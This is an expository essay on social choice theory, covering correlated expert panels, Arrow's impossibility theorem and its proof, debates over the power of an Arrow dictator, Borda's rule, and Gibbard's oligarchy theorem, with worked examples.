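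Even people who never talk to each other usually make some of the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that secret votes can still be correlated because voters rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. If all the engineers rely on an inspection report that is misleading in 15 percent of cases, and most of them are wrong whenever it is misleading, then a group of any size will be right at most about 85 percent of the time. An expert who inspects the bridge herself and is right 90 percent of the time would be more accurate than any such group.

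*Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how much overlap reduces a panel's value. If J experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent experts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI models acting as judges, which makes the nine worth about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, whereas less than one such item would be expected in the whole test if their errors were independent. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three independent votes. As a rough guide, colleagues who are right 60 percent of the time and whose errors are this correlated could never supply the six independent votes needed to outweigh an expert who is right 90 percent of the time.

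So correlation among the colleagues strengthens the case for following an expert whose errors are independent of theirs. Shapley and Grofman also suggest grouping members whose judgements are correlated into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc and then weighting each bloc as if it were one voter. Under this method, six engineers who always agree would together get the weight of one voter.

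Disagreement, however, is not in itself a reason to hand the decision to one person. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that among twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61 percent of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right. Close votes are less reliable. With fourteen advisers at 70 percent, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is eight to six. An independent expert who is right 90 percent of the time should overrule the advisers at eight to six but not at nine to five, so she is more useful here for settling close votes than as a dictator.

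### Conflicts of interest

All of this assumes that the members want the same thing. The abstract of *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush's earlier paper, specifies "identical objectives", and Shapley and Grofman exclude cases in which people's preferences differ so much that they could not agree, even in principle, on the criteria of choice. The engineers all want to know whether the bridge is safe. But if the town then has to choose between repairing it and building a school, residents across the river may prefer the repair and parents the school. Being right about bridges 90 percent of the time gives an engineer no special claim to make that choice for them.

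Shapley and Grofman add that many apparent disagreements about ends are really about a policy's consequences, which an expert can help with. The town could follow the engineer on how long the bridge will last and let the residents vote on what to do about it. Each resident would then be judging her own interests, which she may well know better than the engineer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes jury theorems for this situation too. Under idealised assumptions, majority voting tends to select the option that is better for most residents if each is independently more likely than not to recognise which option is better for her. An expert deciding alone could match this only if she also knew what was good for everyone else and was willing to act on it.

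## Ranking three or more options: Arrow's dictator

Once the engineers have reported on the bridge, the town may have more than two options for using its money. Suppose it can repair the bridge (A), build a school (B) or cut taxes (C), and the three council members rank these options, best first, as ABC, BCA and CAB.

Majority rule always gave a consistent answer with two options, but it doesn't here. Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the council picks, there is another that two of its three members prefer. Condorcet published this "paradox of voting" in 1785.

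The council could vote on two options at a time and drop the loser. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides what the town does.

Cycles are fairly rare if every profile is equally likely. Three agents who rank three options without ties can form 6³ = 216 profiles, and majority rule produces a cycle in 12 of them. But Arrow thought a cycle was visible in Congress, which had been choosing among no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. He gave this example in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article that first set out his theorem.

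The council could avoid cycles by copying one member's ranking, since one person's ranking contains none. Arrow observed that a dictatorship can be as rational as an individual because it involves only one will. He asked whether a method that draws on many wills can be equally consistent.

### Arrow's conditions

Arrow calls a rule dictatorial if there is an individual i such that, for all options x and y, society strictly prefers x to y whenever i does. Unlike the dictatorships discussed so far, such a rule need not copy the dictator's ties. Where she is indifferent, it may follow another individual's ranking or even reverse it. If nobody is ever indifferent, the two definitions coincide.

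Arrow argues against dictators in a single sentence, saying that he was looking for collective methods of choice and that choice by one person isn't collective. He doesn't appeal to equality or to the quality of the decisions, and he says that his conditions are "of course value judgments and could be called into question".

In its modern form, the theorem uses five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile of rankings, with or without ties.
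- Social ordering: the result is itself a ranking, perhaps with ties, so it compares every pair of options and is transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- Independence: society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each agent ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: no agent is an Arrow dictator.

The theorem is that with three or more options and a finite number of agents, no rule meets all five.

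Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, proves a version in which the individual and social rankings are all strict, meaning they have no ties. Only dictatorships then satisfy both unanimity (weak Pareto) and independence. For three agents and three options, there are 6²¹⁶ rules that assign a strict social ranking to every profile, a number with 169 digits. Exactly three of them meet both conditions, one for each possible dictator.

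In 1950, Arrow required the rule to handle a range of profiles wide enough for people to rank some three options in any way, but not every conceivable profile. He also used two conditions in place of weak Pareto. Positive association required that if society prefers x to y, it still does after x rises or stays put in everyone's ranking and nothing else changes. The rule also could not be "imposed", meaning that for any two options x and y, some set of individual rankings must make society prefer y to x.

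Together with independence, these two conditions imply weak Pareto. Since the rule is not imposed, society prefers x to y in at least one profile. If x then moves to the top of everyone's ranking, society still prefers x to y by positive association, and everyone now does too. By independence, society must then prefer x to y in every profile where everyone does. The modern theorem is therefore stronger, because it reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption.

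### The proof for two people

Arrow gave the proof for two people and three options, x, y and z, and noted that the result holds for any larger number of people. The proof considers two cases. Either one person prevails at least once when the two have opposite preferences about a pair of options, or neither ever does.

Suppose that in one profile person 1 prefers x to y, person 2 prefers y to x, and society prefers x to y. By independence, society's ranking of x and y depends only on how the two people rank x and y, so society prefers x to y whenever they disagree in this way. With three options and no ties in either person's ranking, there are 36 profiles, and they disagree in this way in nine of them.

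Now suppose person 1 ranks the options xyz and person 2 ranks them yzx. Society prefers x to y, because person 1 prevails on that pair, and y to z, because both people do. By transitivity, it prefers x to z. But person 2 prefers z to x, so person 1 has prevailed on this pair too, and by independence she will whenever the two disagree in this way. The rows below give her the remaining pairs by the same argument, each combining a pair she has already won with a pair on which both people agree.

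| Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 1 already prevails on | Both prefer | So society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | yzx | x to y | y to z | x to z |
| yxz | zyx | x to z | y to x | y to z |
| yzx | zxy | y to z | z to x | y to x |
| zyx | xzy | y to x | z to y | z to x |
| zxy | xyz | z to x | x to y | z to y |

After the last row, person 1 prevails against person 2 on every pair, whichever option she prefers. When they agree, weak Pareto gives her the same result. For the case where person 1 prefers x to y and person 2 is indifferent, Arrow uses positive association. Since x wins even when person 2 ranks it below y, it can't lose when person 2 raises it level with y. Person 1 is therefore a dictator.

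The modern version neither assumes nor needs positive association. In the textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result*, person 1 ranks the options xyz and person 2 puts y first. Society then prefers x to y and y to z, and hence x to z, whatever person 2 thinks about x and z. The chapter calls this spread of power from one pair to all the others a "contagion property". *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) has a similar step, which shows that anyone who prevails alone against everybody else on one pair is a dictator.

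Suppose instead that neither person ever prevails, so society is indifferent whenever their preferences are opposed. Let person 1 rank the options xyz and person 2 rank them zxy. Both prefer x to y, so society does too. They disagree about y and z, so society ranks those two equally. Society must therefore prefer x to z. But the two people also disagree about x and z, so society should rank those equally as well, which is a contradiction. One of the two must therefore prevail on some pair of options, and that person is a dictator.

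Arrow's conditions rule out the seemingly fair compromise of treating every disagreement between two people as a tie, but only because they require social indifference to be transitive. Without that requirement, the compromise is allowed and is an oligarchy of two in Gibbard's sense. With more than two people, the textbook proof takes the smallest group that can prevail on some pair of options and shows that it has only one member.

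### Five ways out

The theorem shows that the five conditions can't all hold at once. A rule can avoid the contradiction by violating any one of them, so the theorem is not an argument for dictatorship.

| Rule | Result for ABC, BCA, CAB | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship of agent 1 | ABC | Non-dictatorship |
| Pairwise majority | A over B, B over C, C over A | Social ordering |
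| Alphabetical order, whatever people want | ABC | Weak Pareto |
| Borda's rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking | Three-way tie | Independence |
| Pairwise majority, for single-peaked profiles only | None | Unrestricted domain |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions writers who, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That conclusion also requires an argument that a democracy needs all five conditions, and Arrow himself was willing to relax one. He thought the rule might have to work for only some profiles, because people's values might be similar enough that the profiles causing the problem would not arise.

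Single-peaked profiles are the best-known case. The options lie along a line, and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite on either side. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, three bears must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa Bear ranks it hot, warm, cold; Mama Bear cold, warm, hot; and Baby Bear warm, hot, cold. Majorities prefer warm to hot, warm to cold, and hot to cold, so there is no cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked profiles with an odd number of voters never produce a majority cycle, and that the winner is the favourite of the median voter, here Baby Bear.

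This solution depends on the assumption that preferences are single-peaked. The council's three options don't lie on an obvious line, and its members' rankings aren't single-peaked on any line, because if they were, majority rule would have ranked the options.

Another response is to accept the cycle. Saito recounts in *Arrow's Social Ordering as Moral Obligation* that the economist Abram Bergson argued that a minority afraid of exploitation might not mind a government whose decisions cycled. If the winning majority keeps changing, no group always loses. But under a dictatorship, agents 2 and 3 could lose on every question on which they disagree with agent 1, and a consistent ranking may not be worth that to them.

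### Does Arrow's dictator have power?

An Arrow dictator's strict preferences always agree with society's, but agreement isn't the same as control. The economist Aanund Hylland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, made this point about theories that consider only people's actual preferences. With just one profile, a "dictator" is anyone who happens to be on the winning side of every question, even if the procedure is perfectly democratic. For example, the bears' majority ranking is warm, hot, cold, the same as Baby Bear's, so Baby Bear would be a dictator if no other profile counted.

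The Stanford Encyclopedia's own example is Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and takes on those of whoever is nearest. He sits on a committee of three that decides by pairwise majority. Since he always agrees with one of the other two, his side always has two votes. Of the 216 profiles of strict rankings of three options, only 66 can occur if he may sit next to either colleague, and in all 66 the committee's ranking is his. Each of his colleagues disagrees with the committee's ranking in 30 of them. Zelig is therefore the only one who meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, although he is a follower. (He isn't quite powerless, since his choice of seat decides the result when his colleagues disagree.)

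Alexander (2023), in *The gap between formalism and empirical science*, thinks the definition is at fault. Arrow's informal description, that social choices are "based solely on the preferences of one man", is about causes, whereas the formal definition is only an "if … then" statement. It is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, that whenever society does not strictly prefer x to y, neither does i. A person who goes along with whatever society decides fits this definition too, and Alexander suspects that many societies contain such people.

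These objections fail if every profile can occur, as the theorem assumes, because in some profiles agent 1 prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. An Arrow dictator gets her way in those profiles, while Zelig could never disagree with everyone else. With three agents, the other two both oppose agent 1 on a given pair in 54 of the 216 profiles. Agent 1 gets her way in all 54 if she is a dictator and in none under majority rule.

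Alexander regards the phrase "regardless of the orderings of all individuals other than i" as redundant, but the reply depends on it. His formula covers all pairs of options without mentioning profiles, so it describes agreement within a single profile. The full definition requires the rule to follow the dictator in every profile, including those in which everyone else disagrees with her, so someone who merely goes along with society can't meet it.

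In *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, Uhlmann (2023) compares the dictator to a character in a logic puzzle. In any pub with customers, there is someone such that if she is drinking, everyone is drinking. If all the customers are drinking, any of them will do. Otherwise, any customer who isn't drinking will do, because the condition "if she is drinking" is false. The claim is true even if no customer's drinking influences anyone else's. Uhlmann argues that Arrow's dictator may likewise be pivotal "by chance".

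The analogy is imperfect in an important way, because the person in the pub can change from one evening to the next, while an Arrow dictator must be the same person in every profile. The pub is much more like the representative-voter rules mentioned earlier, which may return a different agent's view in each profile.

Bonifacio's proof shows what it takes to get from a dictator who may differ from profile to profile to a single dictator for all profiles. He calls a profile dictatorial if society's ranking matches some agent's and no agent whose ranking differs from society's could change the result by changing her ranking alone. Under majority rule, the profile ABC, ABC, CBA is dictatorial because agent 3 can't overturn the other two. The profile ABC, BAC, ACB has the majority ranking ABC, but it isn't dictatorial because agent 2 can reverse B and C in the result by reversing them in her own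 ranking.

Bonifacio proves that if every profile is dictatorial for a rule, then one agent is the dictator in all of them. The result requires only strict rankings, at least three options and finitely many agents, not weak Pareto or independence. So if nobody who disagrees can ever change the outcome alone, a rule can't have different chance dictators in different profiles.

Uhlmann is right that an Arrow dictator has no coercive power over other voters. She controls the social ranking, and she may use that power well. Saito credits Bergson with observing that a dictator might bring about an equal distribution of goods. Non-dictatorship is therefore a requirement on how society decides, and someone who cares only about results has no reason to insist on it.

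Theorists have also disputed how much power a dictator has. Quesada (2007), in *1 dictator=2 voters*, defined a measure of average power by which a dictator never has more than three voters' worth of power, and has about two voters' worth in large electorates. Fried (2014), in *Taking dictatorship seriously*, replied that people have power over an outcome to the extent that they can change it, so everyone except the dictator has none.

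In the yes-or-no votes discussed earlier, with random preferences, a dictator gets her way twice as often as anyone else. The others have an influence of 0, so they get their way only when they happen to agree with her.

Quesada (2014), in *Taking alleged dictatorship more seriously*, answered that a rule for turning profiles into rankings contains no information about how those rankings came about, so it can't establish causes. Quesada is right about causes, since very different procedures can produce the same results. But we can work out an agent's influence by comparing the results for different profiles, and the rule gives us all of those results. Fried's position is therefore stronger, at least if power means the ability to make a difference.

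### Representative dictators

The mathematician Andranik Tangian accepts that there is a dictator but argues that she may be a good one. Nurmi (2013), reviewing one of his books in *Tangian, Andranik*, explains how Tangian measures this. A person's representativeness on a question is the size of the group that shares her view. Her popularity is the average size of that group over many questions, and her universality is how often she agrees with the majority. In *Dictatorship and Democracy*, Tangian (2020) finds that some Arrow dictators are always "good", meaning more representative than not, and thinks we should see them as presidents or political leaders.

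Some agent always has a popularity of at least half the group. If k of n agents answer yes to a question, then k agents belong to a group of size k and n − k agents belong to a group of size n − k. The average group size per agent is (k² + (n − k)²)/n, which is at least n/2. This holds for every question, so the average popularity is at least n/2, and at least one agent must be at or above the average.

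This is a low standard, however. If 101 people answer questions at random, each agrees with the majority about 54 percent of the time. A dictator who agrees with the majority only that often overrules it on about 46 percent of questions. The case for a representative dictator is stronger when most people share her views, but then other rules would usually reach the same decisions.

The reply about unrestricted profiles doesn't refute Tangian, because he claims only that a well-chosen dictator will seldom need to prevail against everyone else. But this depends on people's preferences staying roughly as they were when they chose her, and she keeps the same power even if those preferences change. Tangian himself warns that a democracy can turn into a dictatorship if circumstances change greatly, for example because rulers hold office for too long.

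### Giving up independence

Usher (2017), in *Interpreting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, thinks the argument about dictators has distracted people from a more useful lesson. He would rename non-dictatorship "diversity" because it requires a rule to respect differences of preference at least enough that no one person always gets her way. People usually assume unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, and deduce a dictator. Usher proposes that one can equally well assume diversity instead of independence, and deduce that independence fails.

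In his example, seven people must all have the same sandwich. Three rank the choices ham, turkey, cheese; two rank them turkey, ham, cheese; and two rank them cheese, turkey, ham. If only ham and turkey are available, turkey wins by four votes to three. If cheese is available too and everyone votes for their favourite, ham wins with three votes, while turkey and cheese get two each. Cheese is a spoiler, an option that can't win but changes which other option wins.

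Usher concludes that no electoral system can rule out spoilers completely, and that we should choose systems in which they are rare. This is a fair reading of the theorem, and he finds it much less alarming than a proof that democracy leads to dictatorship. However, he blurs the distinction between spoilers, which are options that enter or leave, and the theorem's independence condition, which compares two profiles with the same options. The difference hardly matters in the sandwich case. If the two cheese-lovers moved cheese to the bottom of their rankings, turkey would beat ham by four first places to three, even though nobody had changed their mind about turkey and ham.

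Borda's rule violates independence but satisfies Arrow's other conditions. With four options, each voter gives four points to her first choice, three to her second, two to her third and one to her last, and society ranks the options by their totals. The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, because totals are numbers. If everyone prefers x to y, x gets more points than y from every voter and finishes ahead. All voters count equally, so there is no dictator.

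The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which three voters rank four options ABCD, BACD and BACD. B gets 11 points and A gets 10, so B wins. If the first voter changes her ranking to ACDB, B drops to 9 points and A wins. No voter has changed her preference between A and B, so the rule violates independence.

Arrow used the same kind of rule to argue that independence was reasonable. In his example, two voters rank the candidates xyzw and a third ranks them zwxy, which gives x 10 points and z 8. If y drops out and the voters give three, two and one points to the remaining candidates, x and z tie with 7 points each. Everyone preferred x to y, so it seems odd that x loses its lead because y drops out.

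One defence of Borda's rule is that where a voter ranks other options can be evidence of how strongly she prefers A to B. A voter who puts two options between A and B may care more about the difference than one who ranks A and B next to each other. This evidence is weak, since adding two nearly identical options between A and B would widen the gap without changing anyone's feelings. Arrow would also object to the comparison, because he thought comparing the strength of different people's preferences was meaningless.

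A better argument against independence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, is based on fairness. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. One test of fairness is whether either of them would rather have the other's basket. To apply it, society has to know how they rank a third option, in which they swap baskets. Suppose society is deciding whether to give Ann one of Bob's apples and one of his oranges. Ann will always be in favour and Bob against, so their preferences about the transfer alone can't show which distribution is free of envy. Under independence, society can't use their preferences about swapping baskets to make this decision.

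Arrow was less certain about independence when the rankings represent people's tastes for their own consumption. He imagined a distribution of bread and wine that everyone considers fair, in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread. If all the wine were then destroyed, he thought the wine-lovers shouldn't get more than an equal share of the bread, because desires for things that nobody can have shouldn't affect the decision. This argument supports ignoring only unavailable options, but, as the political scientist Gerry Mackie points out, independence also excludes preferences about available ones. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, independence would require society's ranking of Gore and Bush to ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot.

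Mackie's objection shows that "irrelevant" is a misleading name for the information that independence excludes, but using this information can reward dishonest voting. The first voter in the four-option example could have moved B to the bottom of her list dishonestly, to help A. Iain McLean defends independence by arguing that without it, voting methods are open to gross manipulation. When people raised this problem with Borda, he is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people.

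## Rankings that allow ties and gaps: Gibbard's oligarchy

Borda's rule avoids Arrow's dictator by giving up independence. A milder change is to weaken the requirements on the social ranking. Arrow's condition of social ordering requires society to compare every pair of options and its comparisons to be transitive. In the late 1960s, some theorists hoped to avoid a dictator by slightly weakening transitivity. This works, but the only rules it allows are oligarchies.

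### Ties that don't carry over

Transitivity also applies to indifference. If society is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, it must be indifferent between x and z. This requirement is less convincing than the one for strict preference. Suppose the council is split between repairing the bridge and building a school, and ranks them as tied. A second contractor then offers to do the same repair for slightly less money. Everyone prefers the cheaper repair, but the saving is too small to change anyone's mind about the school. The school still ties with both repairs, although the repairs don't tie with each other.

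A social preference is quasi-transitive if its strict preferences are transitive, whether or not indifference is. The economist Amartya Sen recommended this weaker requirement in a seminar that he, Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls taught at Harvard in 1968–69. In 1969 the philosopher Frederic Schick also rejected Arrow's assumption that social indifference is transitive. He concluded that Arrow's premises were not generally admissible and had no significant consequences where they were admissible.

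The proposal also fits Arrow's later defence of transitivity, that it makes a choice independent of the path taken to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the economist Charles Plott made this idea precise in 1973. A group divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses again among the winners. The choice is path independent if every initial division gives the same result. Plott found that quasi-transitivity is enough to guarantee this, without full transitivity, provided that society compares every pair of options.

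Sen's Pareto extension rule used this freedom. Society prefers x to y if everyone thinks x is at least as good as y and at least one person strictly prefers x. All other pairs tie.

Suppose one person ranks the options xyz and another ranks them yzx. Both prefer y to z, so society does too. They disagree about x and y and about x and z, so x ties with both. Full transitivity would then require y and z to tie as well, but quasi-transitivity allows the result. Only z is eliminated, because y beats it, leaving x and y. The outcome is the same if the two people first split the options into groups, choose from each group, and then choose again from the options that remain.

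Path independence holds here only if every tied option advances to the next round. If the two people tossed a coin at each tie, they could pick x over y, then z over x, and end with z, though both prefer y.

### Gibbard's theorem

Sen's rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions, but Sen said that people would not generally find it attractive. Allan Gibbard, a philosophy student in the seminar, showed that other rules of this kind must also have the feature that makes Sen's rule unattractive.

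The theorem keeps Arrow's assumptions of at least three options and finitely many agents, together with unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence. It requires society to compare every pair, but only quasi-transitively. There is then exactly one group of agents, the oligarchy, with two powers:

- If all its members strictly prefer x to y, so does society.
- If any member strictly prefers x to y, society does not strictly prefer y to x.

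If an oligarchy has only one member, that member is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Gibbard called the general case a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right that let a single deputy block decisions in the old Polish parliament.

Weymark (2014), in *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*, dates the original paper to December 1968 or January 1969. In an interview with Adler and Weymark (2021), published as *Allan Gibbard*, Gibbard recalled worrying at first that the theorem did not respond to anything in print. When Schick's article appeared, he rewrote the paper as a reply to it. By then others, including the economists Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein, were proving the same result, and he saw little point in duplicating their work. Both of his papers came out in 2014.

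Weymark (1984) gives a short proof in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do. By weak Pareto, the group of all agents is decisive. Since there are finitely many agents, there is a smallest decisive group, G. As in Arrow's proof, a group that prevails on a single pair against everyone else's opposition is decisive on every pair. Quasi-transitivity is enough to show this.

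Now suppose that agent 1 belongs to G and prefers x to y, but society prefers y to x. By independence, we can place a third option, w, anywhere in people's rankings without affecting this. We place it as follows:

| Agents | Position of w |
|---|---|
| Members of G who prefer x to y, including agent 1 | Between x and y |
| Other members of G | Below both x and y |
| Everyone outside G | Above both x and y |

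All members of G prefer x to w, so society does too. Since society also prefers y to x, it must prefer y to w. Only the "other members" in the second row prefer y to w. There must be some of them, because if all of G preferred x to y, society would as well. Society adopts their preference even though everyone else opposes it, so they are decisive, and without agent 1 they are a smaller group than G. This contradicts the assumption that G is the smallest decisive group. Agent 1 can therefore block a social preference for y over x, and so can every other member of G in the same situation.

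Arrow's proof takes one more step, which shows that any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves a single dictator. The step depends on ties being transitive, so if they aren't, the process can stop at a group with more than one member.

If no oligarch is ever indifferent between two options, society prefers x to y exactly when every oligarch does. When they all prefer x, their joint power to decide makes society prefer it too. Otherwise, at least one of them prefers y and blocks a social preference for x. Society's strict preferences are therefore the intersection of the oligarchs' preferences, and nobody outside the group has any influence. Sanver and Selçuk (2007), in *Sophisticated Preference Aggregation*, find the same pattern in a model where society can prefer x to y to some degree. In that model, society completely prefers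 x to y if and only if all the oligarchs prefer x.

### Can an indifferent oligarch block?

Accounts of the theorem differ on what happens when an oligarch is indifferent. Weymark and the Stanford Encyclopedia give her a veto only over social preferences that oppose her own strict preference. In his informal summary, which Duddy and Piggins (2016) quote at length in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, Gibbard makes the broader claim that society will have no preference when the oligarchs are not unanimous. Read literally, this means that one indifferent oligarch is enough to prevent a decision.

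Sen's Pareto extension rule shows that the literal reading is too strong. Suppose agent 1 prefers x to y, and agents 2 and 3 are indifferent. Society then prefers x to y. Yet agents 2 and 3 are oligarchs, because either could produce a tie by preferring y.

The rule also meets every condition of the theorem. Independence and weak Pareto follow directly from its definition. To check quasi-transitivity, suppose society prefers x to y and y to z. Nobody then ranks y above x or z above y, so everyone thinks x is at least as good as z. Someone strictly prefers x to y, so she also strictly prefers x to z. Society therefore prefers x to z.

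A stricter rule, under which society prefers x to y only if everyone strictly does, meets the same conditions but lets an indifferent agent block. The theorem is therefore compatible with rules that give indifferent agents this power and rules that don't. Sen's version seems better for most purposes, since someone who is indifferent between two options has no complaint if the one somebody else wants is chosen.

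### How often everyone agrees

Gibbard's theorem doesn't determine how large the oligarchy is. If we add anonymity, the oligarchy must contain everyone, because an oligarchy that leaves anyone out violates that condition. If we also strengthen weak Pareto so that one person's strict preference decides when nobody opposes it, only the Pareto extension rule satisfies all the conditions. Sen proved this, and Weymark derives it from Gibbard's theorem.

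When everyone is an oligarch, the rule ranks one option above another only if all agents agree, which they seldom do. Suppose n agents rank the options independently and at random, without ties. The chance that all of them prefer x to y is 1/2ⁿ, as is the chance that all prefer y to x, so the rule decides a given pair with probability 2/2ⁿ. This is 1/4 with three agents and 1/512 with ten.

The probability of deciding a pair depends only on the number of oligarchs. A smaller oligarchy decides more pairs but ignores more people. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power equally and leaving few pairs tied. The table shows this trade-off for a group of ten.

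| Oligarchs | Agents with no influence | Share of pairs decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | All |
| 2 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/512 |

For three agents and three options, there are 216 profiles of strict rankings. The oligarchy of everyone produces a strict ranking in only six of them, when all three agents submit the same ranking. In 102 profiles, nearly half, it leaves all three options tied. One of these is the council's profile of ABC, BCA and CAB. Majority rule produces a cycle in 12 profiles, including the council's, and a strict ranking in the other 204.

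People disagree less about most things than random rankings suggest, but a large group can fail to reach a decision even when its members are nearly unanimous. If each of 100 agents independently has a 99 percent chance of preferring x to y, all 100 prefer x only about 37 percent of the time.

Gibbard objected to oligarchies of every size. A small oligarchy is undemocratic because it can get its way whatever anyone else wants. A large one is fairer but, in the passage Duddy and Piggins quote, its decisions are "paralyzed by the slightest controversy". He concluded that a liberum veto oligarchy is "a terrible way to govern a large group".

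The two halves of this argument rest on different values. Someone who cares only about equal power has no objection to the oligarchy of everyone, and someone who cares only about reaching decisions has no objection to a dictator. Gibbard's argument works against a person who wants a reasonable amount of both, which is presumably why she was looking for an alternative to dictatorship.

### Gaps instead of ties

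Weymark instead keeps full transitivity but relaxes completeness, allowing society to leave some pairs unranked. In a tie, society judges each option to be at least as good as the other, whereas in a gap it makes neither judgement.

With the rankings xyz and yzx, the ties between x and the other two options violated full transitivity, which would require y and z to be tied too. If society instead leaves x unranked against y and z, transitivity no longer requires that tie, and society can prefer y to z.

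This change also leads to an oligarchy. When all the oligarchs strictly prefer one option to another, society still does too, but when two of them have opposite strict preferences, society now leaves the pair unranked. Each oligarch's veto is slightly stronger than before, because an oligarch who prefers x to y can prevent society from judging y to be even as good as x.

| What the social ranking must satisfy | Result when two oligarchs disagree |
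|---|---|
| Compares every pair, quasi-transitive | Tie |
| Fully transitive, may leave gaps | Gap |
| Compares every pair, fully transitive | Cannot arise, since there is only one oligarch |

The third row is Arrow's theorem. Requiring both complete comparison and full transitivity excludes every oligarchy with two or more members.

With anonymity and the stronger Pareto condition, Weymark's version leaves only one rule, which he calls the strong Pareto rule. It ranks x at least as good as y exactly when every agent does, so it is the intersection rule applied to rankings. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, add that when society may leave some pairs unranked, full transitivity and quasi-transitivity permit exactly the same patterns of decisive groups. In both cases, those groups form a filter.

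Leaving gaps describes a divided group more accurately than declaring ties, but if the individual rankings have no ties, the final choice is the same either way. Weymark defines an option as maximal if society prefers nothing else to it, and the same options are maximal whether disagreement produces ties or gaps. In the two-person example, these are x and y.

### Asking for more, or for less

One might add positive responsiveness to reduce indecision, since it requires that any extra support break a tie. If society ranks x at least as high as y, and x then rises against y in someone's ranking and falls against y in nobody's, society must strictly prefer x to y. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that adding this condition to Gibbard's makes dictatorship unavoidable again.

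With at least three agents, this follows quickly from Gibbard's theorem. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are both oligarchs. Agent 1 prefers x to y, while agents 2 and 3 prefer y to x. The two oligarchs disagree, so x and y tie. If agent 3 switches to preferring x, positive responsiveness requires society to prefer x too. But agent 2 can still block that, which is a contradiction, so there can be only one oligarch.

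The argument depends on agent 3, because in a society of two the Pareto extension rule is the same as majority rule on each pair, and it satisfies positive responsiveness without a dictator. In larger societies, either a veto can withstand new support for the alternative it blocks, or one person is a dictator.

Requiring only acyclicity, which is weaker than quasi-transitivity, is more promising at first. A social preference is acyclic if it contains no cycle of strict preferences, so x may be ranked above y and y above z while x and z are tied.

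Suppose four agents are choosing among three options, and society prefers one option to another when at least three agents do. Each of the three preferences in a cycle would need at least three votes, or nine in all. But a single ranking can agree with at most two of those preferences, so four agents can supply at most eight votes. The rule therefore never produces a cycle. It treats everyone equally, and no agent can block the other three, so Gibbard's conclusion doesn't hold without quasi-transitivity.

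However, the rule is not path independent. If the rankings are ABC, ABC, CAB and BCA, society prefers A to B and B to C, while A and C tie. A is the only choice from all three at once, because B loses to A and C loses to B. But if the group first chooses between A and B, A wins and then ties with C, so both A and C are chosen.

The rule also fails when there is a fourth option. With the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, three of the four agents prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, prove that this kind of difficulty is general. If there are more options than agents, any acyclic rule that meets Arrow's other conditions lets some agent veto a minimum number of pairs. The share of pairs that some agent can veto approaches 100 percent as the number of options grows.

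An oligarch has a veto over every pair of alternatives because, under quasi-transitivity, power over one pair spreads to all the others. Bossert and Suzumura explain that acyclicity is too weak for this argument, so an agent with one of these vetoes may be able to block A against B but not C against D. A large electorate choosing among three candidates can therefore avoid the result, but a committee of five drafting a law with hundreds of possible versions can't.

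### What defenders of the Pareto rule say

*Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard, 2014) uses the oligarchy theorem as part of a case against combining two of Arrow's assumptions. The first, independence, here means that society's choice ignores preferences about unavailable options. The second, which Gibbard calls fixity, is that society always chooses by the same social preferences, whatever options are available. Gibbard argues that Arrow's reason for independence undermines fixity. If only people's views about the available options matter, then the relevant information changes when an option becomes unavailable, and society's preference among the remaining options may reasonably change too.

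Recalculating Borda scores after an option drops out is a procedure of this kind. Arrow thought it odd that x could lose its lead over z because another option was removed, but on Gibbard's analysis this needn't be a fault. Gibbard also told Adler and Weymark that independence itself was doubtful, because people's views on unavailable options can show how strongly they feel about the available ones. His example was Patrick Henry's "Give me liberty or give me death".

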